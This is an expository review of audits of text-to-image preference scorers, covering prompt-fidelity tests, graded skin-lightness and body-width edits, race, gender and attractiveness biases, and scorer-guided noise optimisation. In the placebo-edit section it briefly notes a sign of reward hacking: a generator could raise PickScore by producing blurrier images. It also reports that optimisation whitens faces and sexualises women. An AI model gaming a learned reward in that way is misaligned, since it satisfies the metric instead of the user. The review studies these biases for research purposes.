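The largest test of this kind measures whether scorers accept ugliness that the user requested. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and had a language model rewrite each to request two to four features that people usually rate badly, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. In one example from their published data, *aas benchmark 2*, a description of a toilet in a bathroom stall becomes a request for the same scene with no light or shadow and an unfinished look. They generated an image from each version and scored both images under both prompts.

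The researchers used a vision-language model, which agreed well with human raters, to label which image better matched the rewritten prompt. They then counted how often each scorer chose the same image.

| Scorer | Agreement under the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
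| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than guessing. In one pair, it gave 11.56 to the ordinary image and 0.17 to the one the prompt described. It is unlikely that HPSv3 failed because it couldn't interpret the prompts, since the older CLIP and BLIP models did so well. Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to preference training. They note that HPSv3's developers kept only pairs on which annotators agreed strongly, which would remove the votes of people with unusual taste.

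High agreement is harder to interpret than low agreement, because a scorer that always preferred the unattractive image would also do well. CLIP-L's accuracy and F1 score together imply that this image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten or more. Only the scores under the original captions can rule out such a bias. For HPSv3, those scores are available and are higher for the ordinary image, by an average of 1.1 to 9.4 points depending on the generator. HPSv3 therefore usually scores the ordinary image higher whichever picture the user asked for, which means that its preference for conventional images is usually larger than the credit it gives for following the prompt.

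The two images in each pair come from separate generations, so their composition can differ too. For a more tightly controlled test on emotion, the team generated pictures of happy people, used Nano Banana to make the faces angry, fearful or sad, and scored both versions under a prompt that described the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding figures were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP. Only the negative faces were edited, so HPSv3's result could partly reflect a penalty for traces of editing.

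Their test on real photographs is less controlled. They collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and used a generator to make a clean picture of the same content. Under a prompt that requested the blur or grain, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. Each pair compares a photograph with a generated image of a different scene, so the gap includes any preference for generated images. Adding grain or blur to the clean picture in graded steps and scoring each step under both prompts would isolate the effect of the requested flaw.

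## Changing skin lightness and body width in small steps

Changing the lightness of only the skin tests whether a scorer favours lighter or darker people, rather than just how it responds to colour. Xu's audit appears to be the only published one that makes this change in graded steps to test image scorers. Xu tested LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2, using the prompt "a photo" for the three that take one. Xu concludes that the main effect on real photographs is a "fidelity preference", meaning scores fall when the skin becomes either lighter or darker. The data support this well for LAION-Aesthetics, partly for PickScore, and hardly at all for ImageReward and HPSv2.

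### The edit and the two summary numbers

Xu located the skin in each image with colour thresholds and shifted its CIELAB lightness by −15 to +15 units in steps of 5, blending the edge of the mask and leaving everything else the same. The 210 real faces, 30 from each of seven population groups, came from FairFace, a dataset that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) assembled mostly from Flickr photographs and labelled by group. The 54 synthetic faces came from the image generator SDXL.

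Xu's largest shifts, of 15 units, slightly exceed the average difference in measured face lightness between Black and White subjects in one study, but are smaller than the differences a change of camera can produce. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared photographs of 345 people taken with different cameras under the same office lighting, some of them years apart. The measured lightness of the same person's face varied by 38 or 39 units on average between photographs, while the average difference between Black and White subjects was 13 units.

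To describe the resulting skin tone, Xu used the individual typology angle (ITA), a scale from dermatology:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180°/π

L is lightness, and b runs from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. Adding one unit of lightness raised the angle by an average of 2.05° on the real faces and 3.35° on the synthetic ones.

The paper gives no formulas for the two numbers that summarise each scorer's response. The most natural reading is as follows, where Δ(+15) is the average change in score after lightening the skin by 15 units and Δ(−15) the average change after darkening it:

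fidelity index = −½ · [Δ(+15) + Δ(−15)]

asymmetry = Δ(+15) − Δ(−15)

A positive fidelity index means the original scores higher than the average of the two extremes. A positive asymmetry means the lightened version scores higher than the darkened one. For LAION-Aesthetics on real faces, the fidelity index is 0.074 and the asymmetry is 0.032. On this reading, lightening the skin by 15 units lowers the score by 0.058 points, and darkening it by the same amount lowers the score by 0.090.

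### Results on synthetic and real faces

Xu also had each scorer choose the best of four candidates. The drift is the average ITA of the chosen images minus that of a random choice, so a negative drift means the scorer selects darker skin. In the table, "n.s." marks results that were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Scorer | Faces | Fidelity index | Asymmetry | Best-of-4 drift |
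|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | Synthetic | −0.005 (n.s.) | −0.211 | −26.1° |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Real | +0.074 | +0.032 | +0.2° (n.s.) |
| PickScore | Synthetic | +0.256 | −0.051 (n.s.) | −5.2° |
| PickScore | Real | +0.088 | −0.008 (n.s.) | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | Synthetic | −0.019 (n.s.) | +0.014 (n.s.) | −0.2° (n.s.) |
| ImageReward | Real | +0.012 (n.s.) | +0.016 (n.s.) | −1.3° (n.s.) |
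| HPSv2 | Synthetic | +0.0013 | −0.0027 | −14.3° |
| HPSv2 | Real | −0.0008 | +0.0022 | +4.3° |

On synthetic faces, LAION-Aesthetics gave higher scores to darker skin across the whole range. On real faces, it scored the original image near the top and gave slightly higher scores to lighter skin than to darker skin. The size of this effect is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.059.

Xu treats this reversal as limited. Both results are significant and have opposite signs in only four of the 12 comparisons between synthetic and real faces (four scorers, three measures each). One of the four is LAION-Aesthetics on asymmetry, and the other three are HPSv2 on all three measures. PickScore does not reverse on any measure, and Xu describes its drift as only weaker on real faces.

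PickScore's drift in degrees is smaller on real faces than on synthetic ones only because of the ITA scale. Dividing each drift by the number of degrees per unit of lightness gives 5.2 / 3.35 = 1.6 units for synthetic faces and 3.2 / 2.05 = 1.6 units for real ones, so PickScore's selection darkened the skin by the same amount in both sets. With the same conversion, HPSv2's drift is 4.3 units towards darker skin on synthetic faces and 2.1 units towards lighter skin on real ones.

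The paper doesn't say how it draws the four candidates. If they are four versions picked at random from one face's seven, a scorer that always chose the darkest would shift lightness by 12 units on average, or about 40° on synthetic faces. The −26.1° for LAION-Aesthetics would then be about two thirds of the maximum. That figure would also overstate the effect in practice, because candidates in ordinary best-of-n selection differ in pose, lighting and composition, all of which can outweigh skin lightness.

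### Why synthetic and real faces gave different results

Xu attributes the synthetic result mainly to how SDXL renders the images. SDXL may change the lighting and composition when a prompt specifies a different skin tone, so a scorer could give images of people with dark skin higher scores because of the lighting rather than the skin tone.

This doesn't explain the −0.211, which comes from comparing versions of the same face. Whatever lighting SDXL gave that face is present in all seven versions, so it cancels in the subtraction. Xu relies on the same cancellation to argue that differences in photo quality don't distort comparisons between population groups. Rendering differences could have affected a comparison across the 54 synthetic faces, but Xu found no significant relation between skin tone and score there.

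A better explanation is that the effect of the edit depends on the original image. If SDXL lights faces too brightly, for example, darkening them may improve the picture. Rendering would then contribute to the result, but calling it an artifact would be misleading, because the scorer would still give higher scores to the darker versions of these images.

The two sets of faces differ in several ways that could change the response:

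- **Variety.** The synthetic faces come from three scenes and three random seeds, so unusual lighting in one scene would affect a third of them.
- **Resolution.** FairFace images measure 224 × 224 pixels, according to *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), and Kärkkäinen and Joo accepted faces as small as 50 × 50 pixels in the source photographs.
- **Starting colour.** The ITA responds most to lightness when L is near 50, and usually responds more when the skin is less yellow. The steeper response on synthetic faces therefore suggests that their skin started closer to medium lightness, was less yellow, or both.

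Another generator might produce a different result again. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) measured an average skin lightness of 57.5 for SDXL and 66.5 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, and found that SDXL produced a narrower range of skin tones than earlier versions. Xu's prompts asked for six specific skin tones, so these averages don't apply directly to Xu's images.

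Xu concludes that only tests on real photographs can establish the direction and size of a bias. That makes sense for a scorer used to filter photographs, but best-of-n selection and fine-tuning apply the scorer to generated images, so the synthetic result may be more relevant there. Real photographs may even be less similar to the scorers' training data. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, point out that most of the preference scorers they tested, including PickScore and ImageReward, were trained only on generated images.

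An auditor could use the existing data to plot each face's asymmetry against its original skin lightness, for real and synthetic faces together. If the two sets fell on the same curve, starting lightness would explain the difference. Shrinking the synthetic faces to FairFace's resolution and repeating the test with other generators would check the remaining explanations.

### What the placebo edits show

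The term "fidelity preference" can be misleading, because a scorer receives one image at a time and can't measure how far an edit departs from the original. A plausible reason for the pattern is that cameras and photographers usually choose a suitable exposure for the face, so a shift in either direction makes the picture look slightly worse.

Xu tested whether the penalty is specific to skin by making three placebo edits to the same 210 photographs. The first applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. The second rotated all hues by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction. The third softened the image, using a Gaussian blur for one half of the scale and shrinking and re-enlarging for the other. The table gives the fidelity index for each edit. A negative index means the scorer scored the altered images higher.

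| Scorer | Skin lightness | Lightness elsewhere | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | +0.012 (n.s.) | +0.010 (n.s.) | −0.040 | +0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Only LAION-Aesthetics penalises all four edits. PickScore penalises three but rewards blur, and this reward is about four times as large as its penalty for a change in skin lightness. Its score starts to rise once the blur is fairly strong. Xu calls this a mild sign of reward hacking, since a generator could raise its score by producing softer pictures. Alternatively, the score may rise because blur hides noise and compression artifacts in small, enlarged Flickr faces. Repeating the test on sharp, high-resolution portraits would show which explanation is right.

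The comparison between skin and non-skin lightness is the most informative. For LAION-Aesthetics, the penalty for changing the rest of the image was 0.81 times the penalty for changing the skin (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio was 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Xu correctly describes the penalties as statistically indistinguishable, but this doesn't show that they are equal. The data are compatible with LAION-Aesthetics penalising skin changes almost twice as much as changes elsewhere. To show equality, an auditor could set a margin in advance, such as 20% either side of 1, and require the whole interval to fall inside it, which neither scorer's interval does.

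The scorers may be penalising mismatched lighting, an explanation this placebo can't rule out. Lightening only the face and darkening only the background both make the face stand out more, and both can make it look as if it were lit in another scene. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture would change the skin while largely preserving its contrast with the background. If the penalty then disappeared, mismatched lighting would be the likely cause.

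The hue rotation isn't a true placebo for skin colour, because it leaves lightness alone but turns skin redder or yellower. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) argue in *Beyond Skin Tone* that audits should measure this as a separate dimension of skin colour. When they made faces redder, Microsoft's face-analysis service classified more unsmiling people as smiling, and its accuracy on them fell from 81% to 70%. The rotation also changes the ITA, because the formula includes b. Skin with L = 60, a = 15 and b = 18 has an ITA of 29°. Rotating its hue by 30 degrees changes the ITA to 23° in one direction and 51° in the other. PickScore's penalty for hue rotation could therefore be partly an effect of skin colour.

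For the placebos, Xu reports only the fidelity index and not the asymmetry, which is where a demographic preference would appear. LAION-Aesthetics leans slightly towards lighter skin on real faces, but it may lean towards lighter backgrounds by the same amount, in which case the result would reflect a preference for brighter images.

Xu also cites Taylor and colleagues, who suggest that LAION-Aesthetics is better described as a measure of photorealism. This supports Xu only loosely, because a portrait with slightly darker skin is still a photograph, and a scorer could prefer photographs to abstract paintings without reacting to a small change in exposure.

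### HPSv2 only looks insensitive

Xu concludes that HPSv2 is insensitive because its raw fidelity index is about 90 times smaller than that of LAION-Aesthetics, but HPSv2's raw scores barely vary. Mannering and colleagues used three generators to make 5,000 images each for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The standard deviation of the scores from HPSv2.1, the updated version, was between 0.009 and 0.018.

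Even large changes in how images are selected move the average HPS score very little. *TTS-VAR* (2025) used different scorers to choose among partly generated images, and the average was about 0.005 higher with ImageReward than with an aesthetic predictor. Xu's asymmetries for HPSv2, −0.0027 and +0.0022, are about half that size.

A rough standardisation is possible for LAION-Aesthetics too. Of the 14,112 WikiArt portraits scored by Taylor and colleagues, half scored above 5.90, 40% scored at least 6, and 5% at least 6.5. A bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.37 fits all three figures. Dividing the results for real faces by these standard deviations gives:

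| Measure | LAION-Aesthetics | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity index, skin lightness | +0.20 | −0.04 to −0.09 |
| Asymmetry, skin lightness | +0.09 | +0.12 to +0.24 |
| Fidelity index, blur | +1.2 | −0.7 to −1.5 |

Xu is right that HPSv2 shows no fidelity preference for skin lightness. But its bias towards lighter skin is at least as large as that of LAION-Aesthetics, relative to the ordinary variation in scores. HPSv2 also appears to reward blur about as strongly as LAION-Aesthetics penalises it, although the paper names only PickScore as rewarding blur.

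These conversions are approximate because the standard deviations come from painted portraits and generated faces instead of FairFace photographs, and those for HPSv2 come from a later version. They are still more informative than raw scores, and HPSv2's best-of-4 drift is consistent with them. A difference in units explains the drift more simply than Xu's account, in which selection amplifies an effect too small to matter. Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided the problem in their audit by rescaling every scorer's results to the same variance and also comparing ranks.

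### Differences between population groups

An average over all faces can hide opposite responses in different groups. Xu therefore calculated the fidelity index and the asymmetry separately for FairFace's seven groups.

Testing all the groups jointly, as described earlier, prevented a false positive for the gap between East Asian and Indian faces in LAION-Aesthetics. The joint tests covered two measures for each of four scorers. After correction, only HPSv2's results remained significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.024 on both measures. PickScore's result for penalty strength came close, at 0.057. With 30 faces per group, the tests could easily have missed differences for the other scorers. In a separate check of how skin tone related to score, Xu found that even the direction of the estimate was unstable with subsets of 30 or 60 photographs.

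HPSv2's asymmetry was positive for White and Middle Eastern faces and negative for Black faces. It tended to prefer light faces made lighter and dark faces made darker, a pattern that is not visible in the average of +0.0022. Xu describes this as a small signal worth following up. Given how little HPSv2's scores vary, the pattern may be the most important demographic result in the audit.

This result also supports the view that the effect depends on the starting image, this time using only real photographs. With more Black faces in the sample, HPSv2's average asymmetry could have been near zero or negative. The result doesn't show that HPSv2 scores one group above another, because every comparison is between versions of the same person.

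### Why the body-width test failed

Xu repeated the procedure with body width, using 54 SDXL images of people with six body types. The edit stretched or squeezed the torso to between 80% and 120% of its original width and faded out towards the head and legs. LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward all scored the original highest, with fidelity indices of 0.110, 0.078 and 0.040. Their scores did not significantly favour widening or narrowing.

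The distortion itself may have lowered the scores. The narrowest version moved pixels by a median of 0.149 of the image's width and the widest by 0.099, an average of 0.124. In a regression, one unit of distortion lowered the three scorers' scores by 0.813, 0.680 and 0.307. Multiplying these by 0.124 gives drops of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.04, close to the three fidelity indices. Distortion alone can therefore account for nearly all of the pattern. The match also supports reading the fidelity index as an average of the two ends, because a sum would be twice as large.

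After removing differences between base images, Xu found a correlation of −0.396 between score and distortion and +0.004 between score and measured body width. The paper takes this as evidence that the scorers respond to distortion and hardly at all to true width. Only the first correlation is informative, because the width measure didn't work. It compared the width of the torso with the width of the whole silhouette, and the edit explained only 2% of its variation. In about 23% of the images, it was stuck near its maximum. Scores could have depended strongly on actual body width and still shown no correlation with this measure.

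HPSv2's asymmetry was +0.0037, meaning that it scored the widened bodies above the narrowed ones. Squeezing distorted the images more than stretching did, but this would explain only about 0.001 of the difference. The remainder is small in raw units but could be noticeable on HPSv2's scale. By contrast, when Mannering and colleagues edited photographs to make faces look chubbier, HPSv2.1's scores tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.58. Their edits may also have changed how attractive the faces looked, and neither experiment isolates body size well enough to show whether these models favor larger or smaller bodies.

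Xu's pilot study of 62 athletes described body shape with a 3D model and found that scores from LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2 were significantly related to one of the model's shape values. That value was also related to sport, since weightlifters and powerlifters are more muscular. After adjustment for height, sex and sport, the slope for LAION-Aesthetics fell from −0.067 to −0.024 and the slope for HPSv2 from −0.0012 to −0.0009, and neither remained significant. Other differences between the athletes probably explain much of the LAION-Aesthetics relationship, since its slope shrank by almost two thirds. The HPSv2 slope shrank by only a quarter, and the sample is too small to conclude that the relationship disappeared.

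Xu suggests photographing people of different builds in the same clothes, pose and setting. This would remove the distortion but bring back differences between individuals, so it would need many people. A generative editor could instead redraw the same person with another build, but it could also change the face, clothes or background. The editors Seo and colleagues tested often lightened skin when no one had asked for it.

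### Three conditions for testing an attribute this way

Xu contrasts the two experiments to derive three conditions that an attribute must meet before small edits to one image can measure a bias.

| Condition | Skin lightness | Body width |
|---|---|---|
| The edit leaves composition, pose and background unchanged | Met | Not met: widening the torso moves the surrounding pixels |
| The edit is reversible and adds few artifacts | Met: no skin pixels were clipped | Not met: distortion lowered the scores of all four scorers |
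| A continuous measure follows the edit | Met: the edit explains 79% of the variation in ITA on real faces and 88% on synthetic ones | Not met: the edit explains 2% of the variation in measured width |

An auditor can check these conditions before running any scorer, so they are useful for planning. Small changes in saturation, for example, would meet all three.

Checking the second condition covers only the artifacts on the auditor's list. Clipping was the only artifact Xu measured for skin, and it never occurred at these doses, so the regression meant to correct for artifacts had nothing to correct. The regression would not have detected a visible mask edge or a face that no longer matched the lighting of its surroundings.

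For the third condition, ITA measures the dose well within one photograph but is much less reliable for comparing people across photographs. Howard and colleagues measured their subjects' skin directly with a colormeter and found that these measurements had a correlation of only 0.45 with skin lightness in photographs from different cameras and dates. With a single camera and a correction based on a grey background, the correlation rose to 0.92. An auditor could therefore use ITA to describe how much an edit changed a FairFace portrait, but not to sort the people in FairFace by skin tone.

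An attribute can also meet all three conditions and still be narrower than the one people care about. Skin lightness is one of many features people use to judge race, and Kärkkäinen and Joo found that it does not distinguish East Asian from White faces in their data. Xu therefore makes no claim about racial groups themselves. An edit that changed apparent race or gender would have to alter the shape of the face and often the hair, so it would fail at least the first two conditions.

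## Changing depicted gender, race and facial attributes

Since small, clean edits don't work for gender or race, auditors compare whole images made to match in other ways. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared such images for race and gender, while Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, including attractiveness. Both teams also used scorers to steer image generators, which partly tests whether a preference measured on finished images predicts what happens when the scorer is used.

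### Race and gender in three matched datasets

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP on three datasets made with different tools: CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS. They scored the images under four sets of prompts:

- words for warmth and competence, such as "friendly" and "skilled", from a psychological model of stereotypes
- words for status, beliefs and sociability, such as "poor", "liberal" and "dishonest", from another such model
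- descriptors from DALL-Eval, an earlier test of image generators, such as "thug" and "exotic"
- occupations

A typical prompt is "A photo of a friendly person" or "A photo of a nurse". In SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, the researchers paired each occupation prompt only with images of that occupation. CausalFace shows heads on a white background, so only the face can connect an image with a job.

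For each scorer, dataset and prompt, they fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

They first rescaled the scores within each dataset and scorer to a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 0.2 means a fifth of a standard deviation. The last coefficient captures effects that race and gender don't have separately. Suppose the average scores are as follows:

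| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Black | 0.0 | −0.4 |

White men, the baseline, score 0.2. Black men and White women each score 0.2 lower, so Black women would score −0.2 if the two effects simply added. They score −0.4, so the interaction β₃ is −0.2. In this coding, β₂ is the gender gap among White people only, while the average gap over both races is −0.3. The paper describes β₂ as the overall difference between women and men, which is correct only if the coding averages over races or the interaction is zero.

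The paper presents its coefficients and average ranks in charts and summarises them in words, so their sizes are hard to compare with those from other audits. The researchers counted a coefficient as significant at p < 0.05 and reported no correction for the many prompts they tested.

#### Occupations

Occupation prompts produced the largest gender gaps, especially on CausalFace. On average across scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps named an occupation, as did 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. These counts are less striking given that the two psychological models supply only 39 different adjectives, while SocialCounterfactuals, the source of the occupation list, covers 260 occupations. If the audit used all 260, about 26 of the top 30 prompts would name an occupation by chance, or somewhat fewer after counting the DALL-Eval descriptors.

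Scorers tended to give higher scores to faces of the gender that makes up most of an occupation's workforce. Abdel Magid and colleagues found this by plotting each occupation's gender coefficient against women's share of its workforce in US labour statistics. They report the relationship as a correlation but don't give a correlation coefficient.

Scores also leaned towards men. Men's faces still scored higher in many occupations with a female majority, but women's faces did not score higher in occupations with a male majority. A scorer's gender gaps can closely follow employment figures and still favour men. Suppose the gap, women's score minus men's, is 0.01 × (women's share − 57), with the share in percent. The gap correlates perfectly with women's share, but men's faces score higher in every occupation that is less than 57% female.

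Choosing images with a scorer that slightly favours the majority gender in an occupation can remove most images of the minority. One could defend the preference itself as following employment figures, since a nurse in a photograph is more likely to be a woman. But suppose a generator draws women in 60% of its pictures for some occupation, matching their real share, and the scorer slightly favours women for it. If the pictures are otherwise equally good, the highest-scoring of four will show a woman 97% of the time, because only 3% of batches contain no women.

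#### Ranks within a matched set

The second analysis ranks the images in each matched set by score, with 1 for the highest, and averages the ranks for each racial group. The average rank measures how consistently a group is preferred, not by how much. In CausalFace, a set has six race-gender versions of one face. If the two White versions always score 0.001 above the rest, their average rank is 1.5, the same as if the gap were 1.

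HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, and they ranked images of White men above images of White women. The order was the same under unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, by contrast, ranked images of White people above images of Black people under flattering prompts and below them under unflattering ones.

Abdel Magid and colleagues interpret the constant order as a built-in preference for White people. However, all three datasets contain generated images, and the same pattern would appear if the generators drew White faces best, because those faces would look better under every prompt. CausalFace includes human ratings of how fake each face looks, so adding those ratings to the regression would be an easy way to check this.

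Differences in rendering can't explain VQAScore's reversal, because the images are the same under both kinds of prompt. The reversal is therefore the audit's strongest evidence that a scorer associates race with character. A test with only a neutral prompt could miss this, since the two gaps have opposite signs.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu et al., 2025) found a different ranking for HPS. It used the generator FLUX to make 100 images for each combination of ethnicity and activity, then scored them under prompts that leave ethnicity open, such as "A person is baking cookies". Of seven ethnic groups, HPSv2.0 scored images of White people lowest and images of Middle Eastern people highest, with a gap of about half a standard deviation. FLUX made these images separately, so backgrounds and lighting could differ between groups. Still, the different rankings suggest that HPS's ranking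 depends partly on the image generator.

Mannering and colleagues note that MJ-Bench, a benchmark for models that judge generated images, also found that such models can be biased by race and gender. Its bias tests summarise how unequal a judge's scores are across demographic groups. That is useful for ranking judges, but a measure of inequality alone doesn't show which groups get higher scores, which an auditor needs to know to predict what a generator will learn.

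### Forty facial attributes

Mannering and colleagues started from 100 photographs in CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits with 40 yes/no labels such as "young", "chubby" and "attractive". They used a diffusion autoencoder to edit each attribute of each photograph at four random strengths between −0.5 and 0.5, which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image under the prompt "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between edit strength and score. The table includes MPS, another scorer trained on human preferences.

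| Scorer | "Attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55, lipstick 0.51 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45, young 0.37 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
| CLIP | not in top five | heavy makeup −0.33, lipstick −0.31 |
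| LAION-Aesthetics | not in top five | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |

These are large effects. If the edit strengths were evenly spread, a correlation of 0.68 means that moving across the full range raises the score by about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.0 for ImageReward. The evidence that attractiveness matters most is strong for HPSv2.1 and probably PickScore, but weaker for the other two scorers where it comes first. With 400 images per attribute, correlations near 0.5 have a margin of error of at least 0.07, and MPS has a tie for first place.

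CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics showed no such pattern. They served as controls because neither was trained on choices between generated images. PickScore is a fine-tuned CLIP, yet lipstick raises its score and lowers CLIP's, so preference training probably caused the reversal.

#### What the "attractive" edit also changes

Like the gender edits, the "attractive" edit also changes correlated traits. It makes faces younger and adds makeup, because people labelled attractive in CelebA-HQ are more often young and wearing makeup. PickScore's correlations with "young" and "lipstick" are nearly as high as its correlation with "attractive", as one would expect if the three edits overlap. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the editor may change correlated attributes and image quality, and that these edits alone can't show that attractiveness is the cause.

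The correlations are evidence against some simple explanations, such as that PickScore responds only to youth. If it did, the "young" edit should move the score at least as much as the "attractive" edit does. This argument assumes that a strength of 0.5 is an equally large change for both edits, which isn't guaranteed. A better test would be to subtract the youth and makeup directions from the "attractive" direction and repeat the experiment.

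#### The checks on real photographs

To rule out editing artifacts, the team also scored unedited photographs. They focused on HPSv3, the only preference scorer in the group trained partly on real photographs. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with both the beauty ratings in SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces that people rated from 1 to 5, and the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ.

These pictures weren't edited, so editing artifacts can't explain the correlation between attractiveness and scores. Other confounds remain, because this again compares groups of existing images. Attractive people in the sample may be younger, wear more makeup or have better photographers. A correlation of 0.35 also means that attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores.

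A further analysis uses lasso regression to predict the score from all 40 labels while penalising the size of the coefficients. As the penalty grows, coefficients drop to zero one after another. "Attractive" lasted longest, until a penalty of 0.63, followed by "wearing hat", until 0.25. That "attractive" lasted longest adds nothing new, because the last label to disappear in a lasso on standardised labels is always the one with the strongest simple correlation with the score.

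Once "attractive" is in the model, neither "young" nor "heavy makeup" improves the prediction of HPSv3's score much, so neither seems to be the cause by itself. They could still be the cause together. Suppose HPSv3 gives equal credit for youth, makeup and smooth skin, and the people who labelled the photographs used the same three cues to judge attractiveness. The "attractive" label would then predict the score better than any one of the cues, even though HPSv3 responds only to the cues. Whether to call that a preference for attractiveness is partly a matter of definition, but the distinction matters to someone trying to correct the bias.

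#### People share the preference

Mannering's team also tested whether people do the same thing. They told 47 participants that they would be ranking AI-generated faces, then showed them sets of four faces, two of which were real photographs. Between the two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. This happened whether they were told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) or "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006), though the effect was larger for aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

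The scorers therefore seem to have learned a real pattern in the votes. It is still a bias if people asked to judge image quality would not want a face's looks to count. ImageReward's low correlation fits this explanation, because its annotators were told to judge fidelity to the prompt, image quality and harmlessness.

The preference can also affect leaderboards. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from their participants' choices. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished about 124 Elo points ahead. When the real faces were more attractive, they finished only about 12 points ahead, although the attractiveness gap was also much smaller in that match. The researchers present this as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of any existing one.

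### Steering a generator with the score

Some generators turn random noise into a finished image in a single step. ReNO, the noise-adjustment method introduced earlier, works with such a generator G as follows:

1. Draw random noise ε and generate the image G(ε, x) for prompt x.
2. Score the image.
3. Calculate how each number in ε would have to change to raise the score, and move ε a small step that way.
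4. Generate a new image and repeat, typically 20 to 100 times.

In symbols, each step is

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · r(x, G(ε, x))]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise, η sets the step size, K keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives, and λ sets how strongly the scorer pulls. A negative λ lowers the score instead.

#### Shifts in perceived race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to start from images such as a picture of a Black woman doctor and optimise them under prompts that mention neither race nor gender. Generators seldom produce such images from these prompts, so the team first searched for noise that produced them. They then classified each image before and after optimisation.

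They rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race because it is sensitive to lighting and ignores features such as hair texture. They instead used the Chicago Face Database, in which the people photographed state their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits in each of eight race-gender groups, then assigned every generated image to the group with the closest average.

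This method classified 62% of the 1,800 starting images as White. The first column below averages over the Asian, Black and Latino starting groups. The other two columns combine the published percentages with the size of each group.

| Scorer | Non-White images that became White | White share after raising the score | White share after lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 95% | 52% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 90% | 63% |
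| CLIP | 36% | 67% | 60% |
| PickScore | 21% | 54% | 63% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 20% | 44% | 66% |
| Control | 20% | 61% | 62% |

The control reward measures only the amount of fine detail and isn't learned from human data. Even so, 20% of non-White images were classified as White after optimisation with it, so some drift comes from optimisation itself or from classification errors. The rates for HPS and ImageReward were far higher. Lowering the HPS score instead of raising it also reversed the direction of the change, which general disturbance to the images wouldn't explain.

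PickScore and LAION-Aesthetics instead reduced the White share, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. For LAION-Aesthetics, this fits Xu's finding that it favoured darker skin on synthetic faces. But HPSv2 also favoured darker skin on those faces, while HPS made nearly everyone White in this experiment, so a scorer's response to race evidently can't be inferred from its response to skin lightness.

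Two features of the design limit comparisons between scorers. First, the weight λ on the scorer during optimisation ranged from 0.01 for CLIP to 5.0 for HPS, following ReNO's defaults, so part of the difference between scorers may come from these weights. Second, the classifier is a CLIP network, so optimising for a scorer built on similar technology could change an image's embedding more than its appearance. The paper reports no human check of the labels.

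Raising ImageReward's score turned 39% of women into men and 10% of men into women, compared with 9% and 3% for the control. With HPS, 16% of women became men when the score was raised and 24% when it was lowered, which shows no clear preference for men. The true drift may be larger for both scorers, because prompts for eight of the 15 occupations have a slot for "her" or "his", as in "a photo of a chef cooking in her kitchen". If the pronoun stayed in the prompt during optimisation, it would have made the depicted gender less likely to change.

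#### Sexualisation

A separate experiment used prompts that do name gender, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier sorted the images into neutral content and three levels of unsafe content. After optimisation with PickScore, the share of images classified as unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin's share of the visible person, measured by counting pixels, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to the classifier judging women more strictly. In some examples, people lose their clothes during optimisation.

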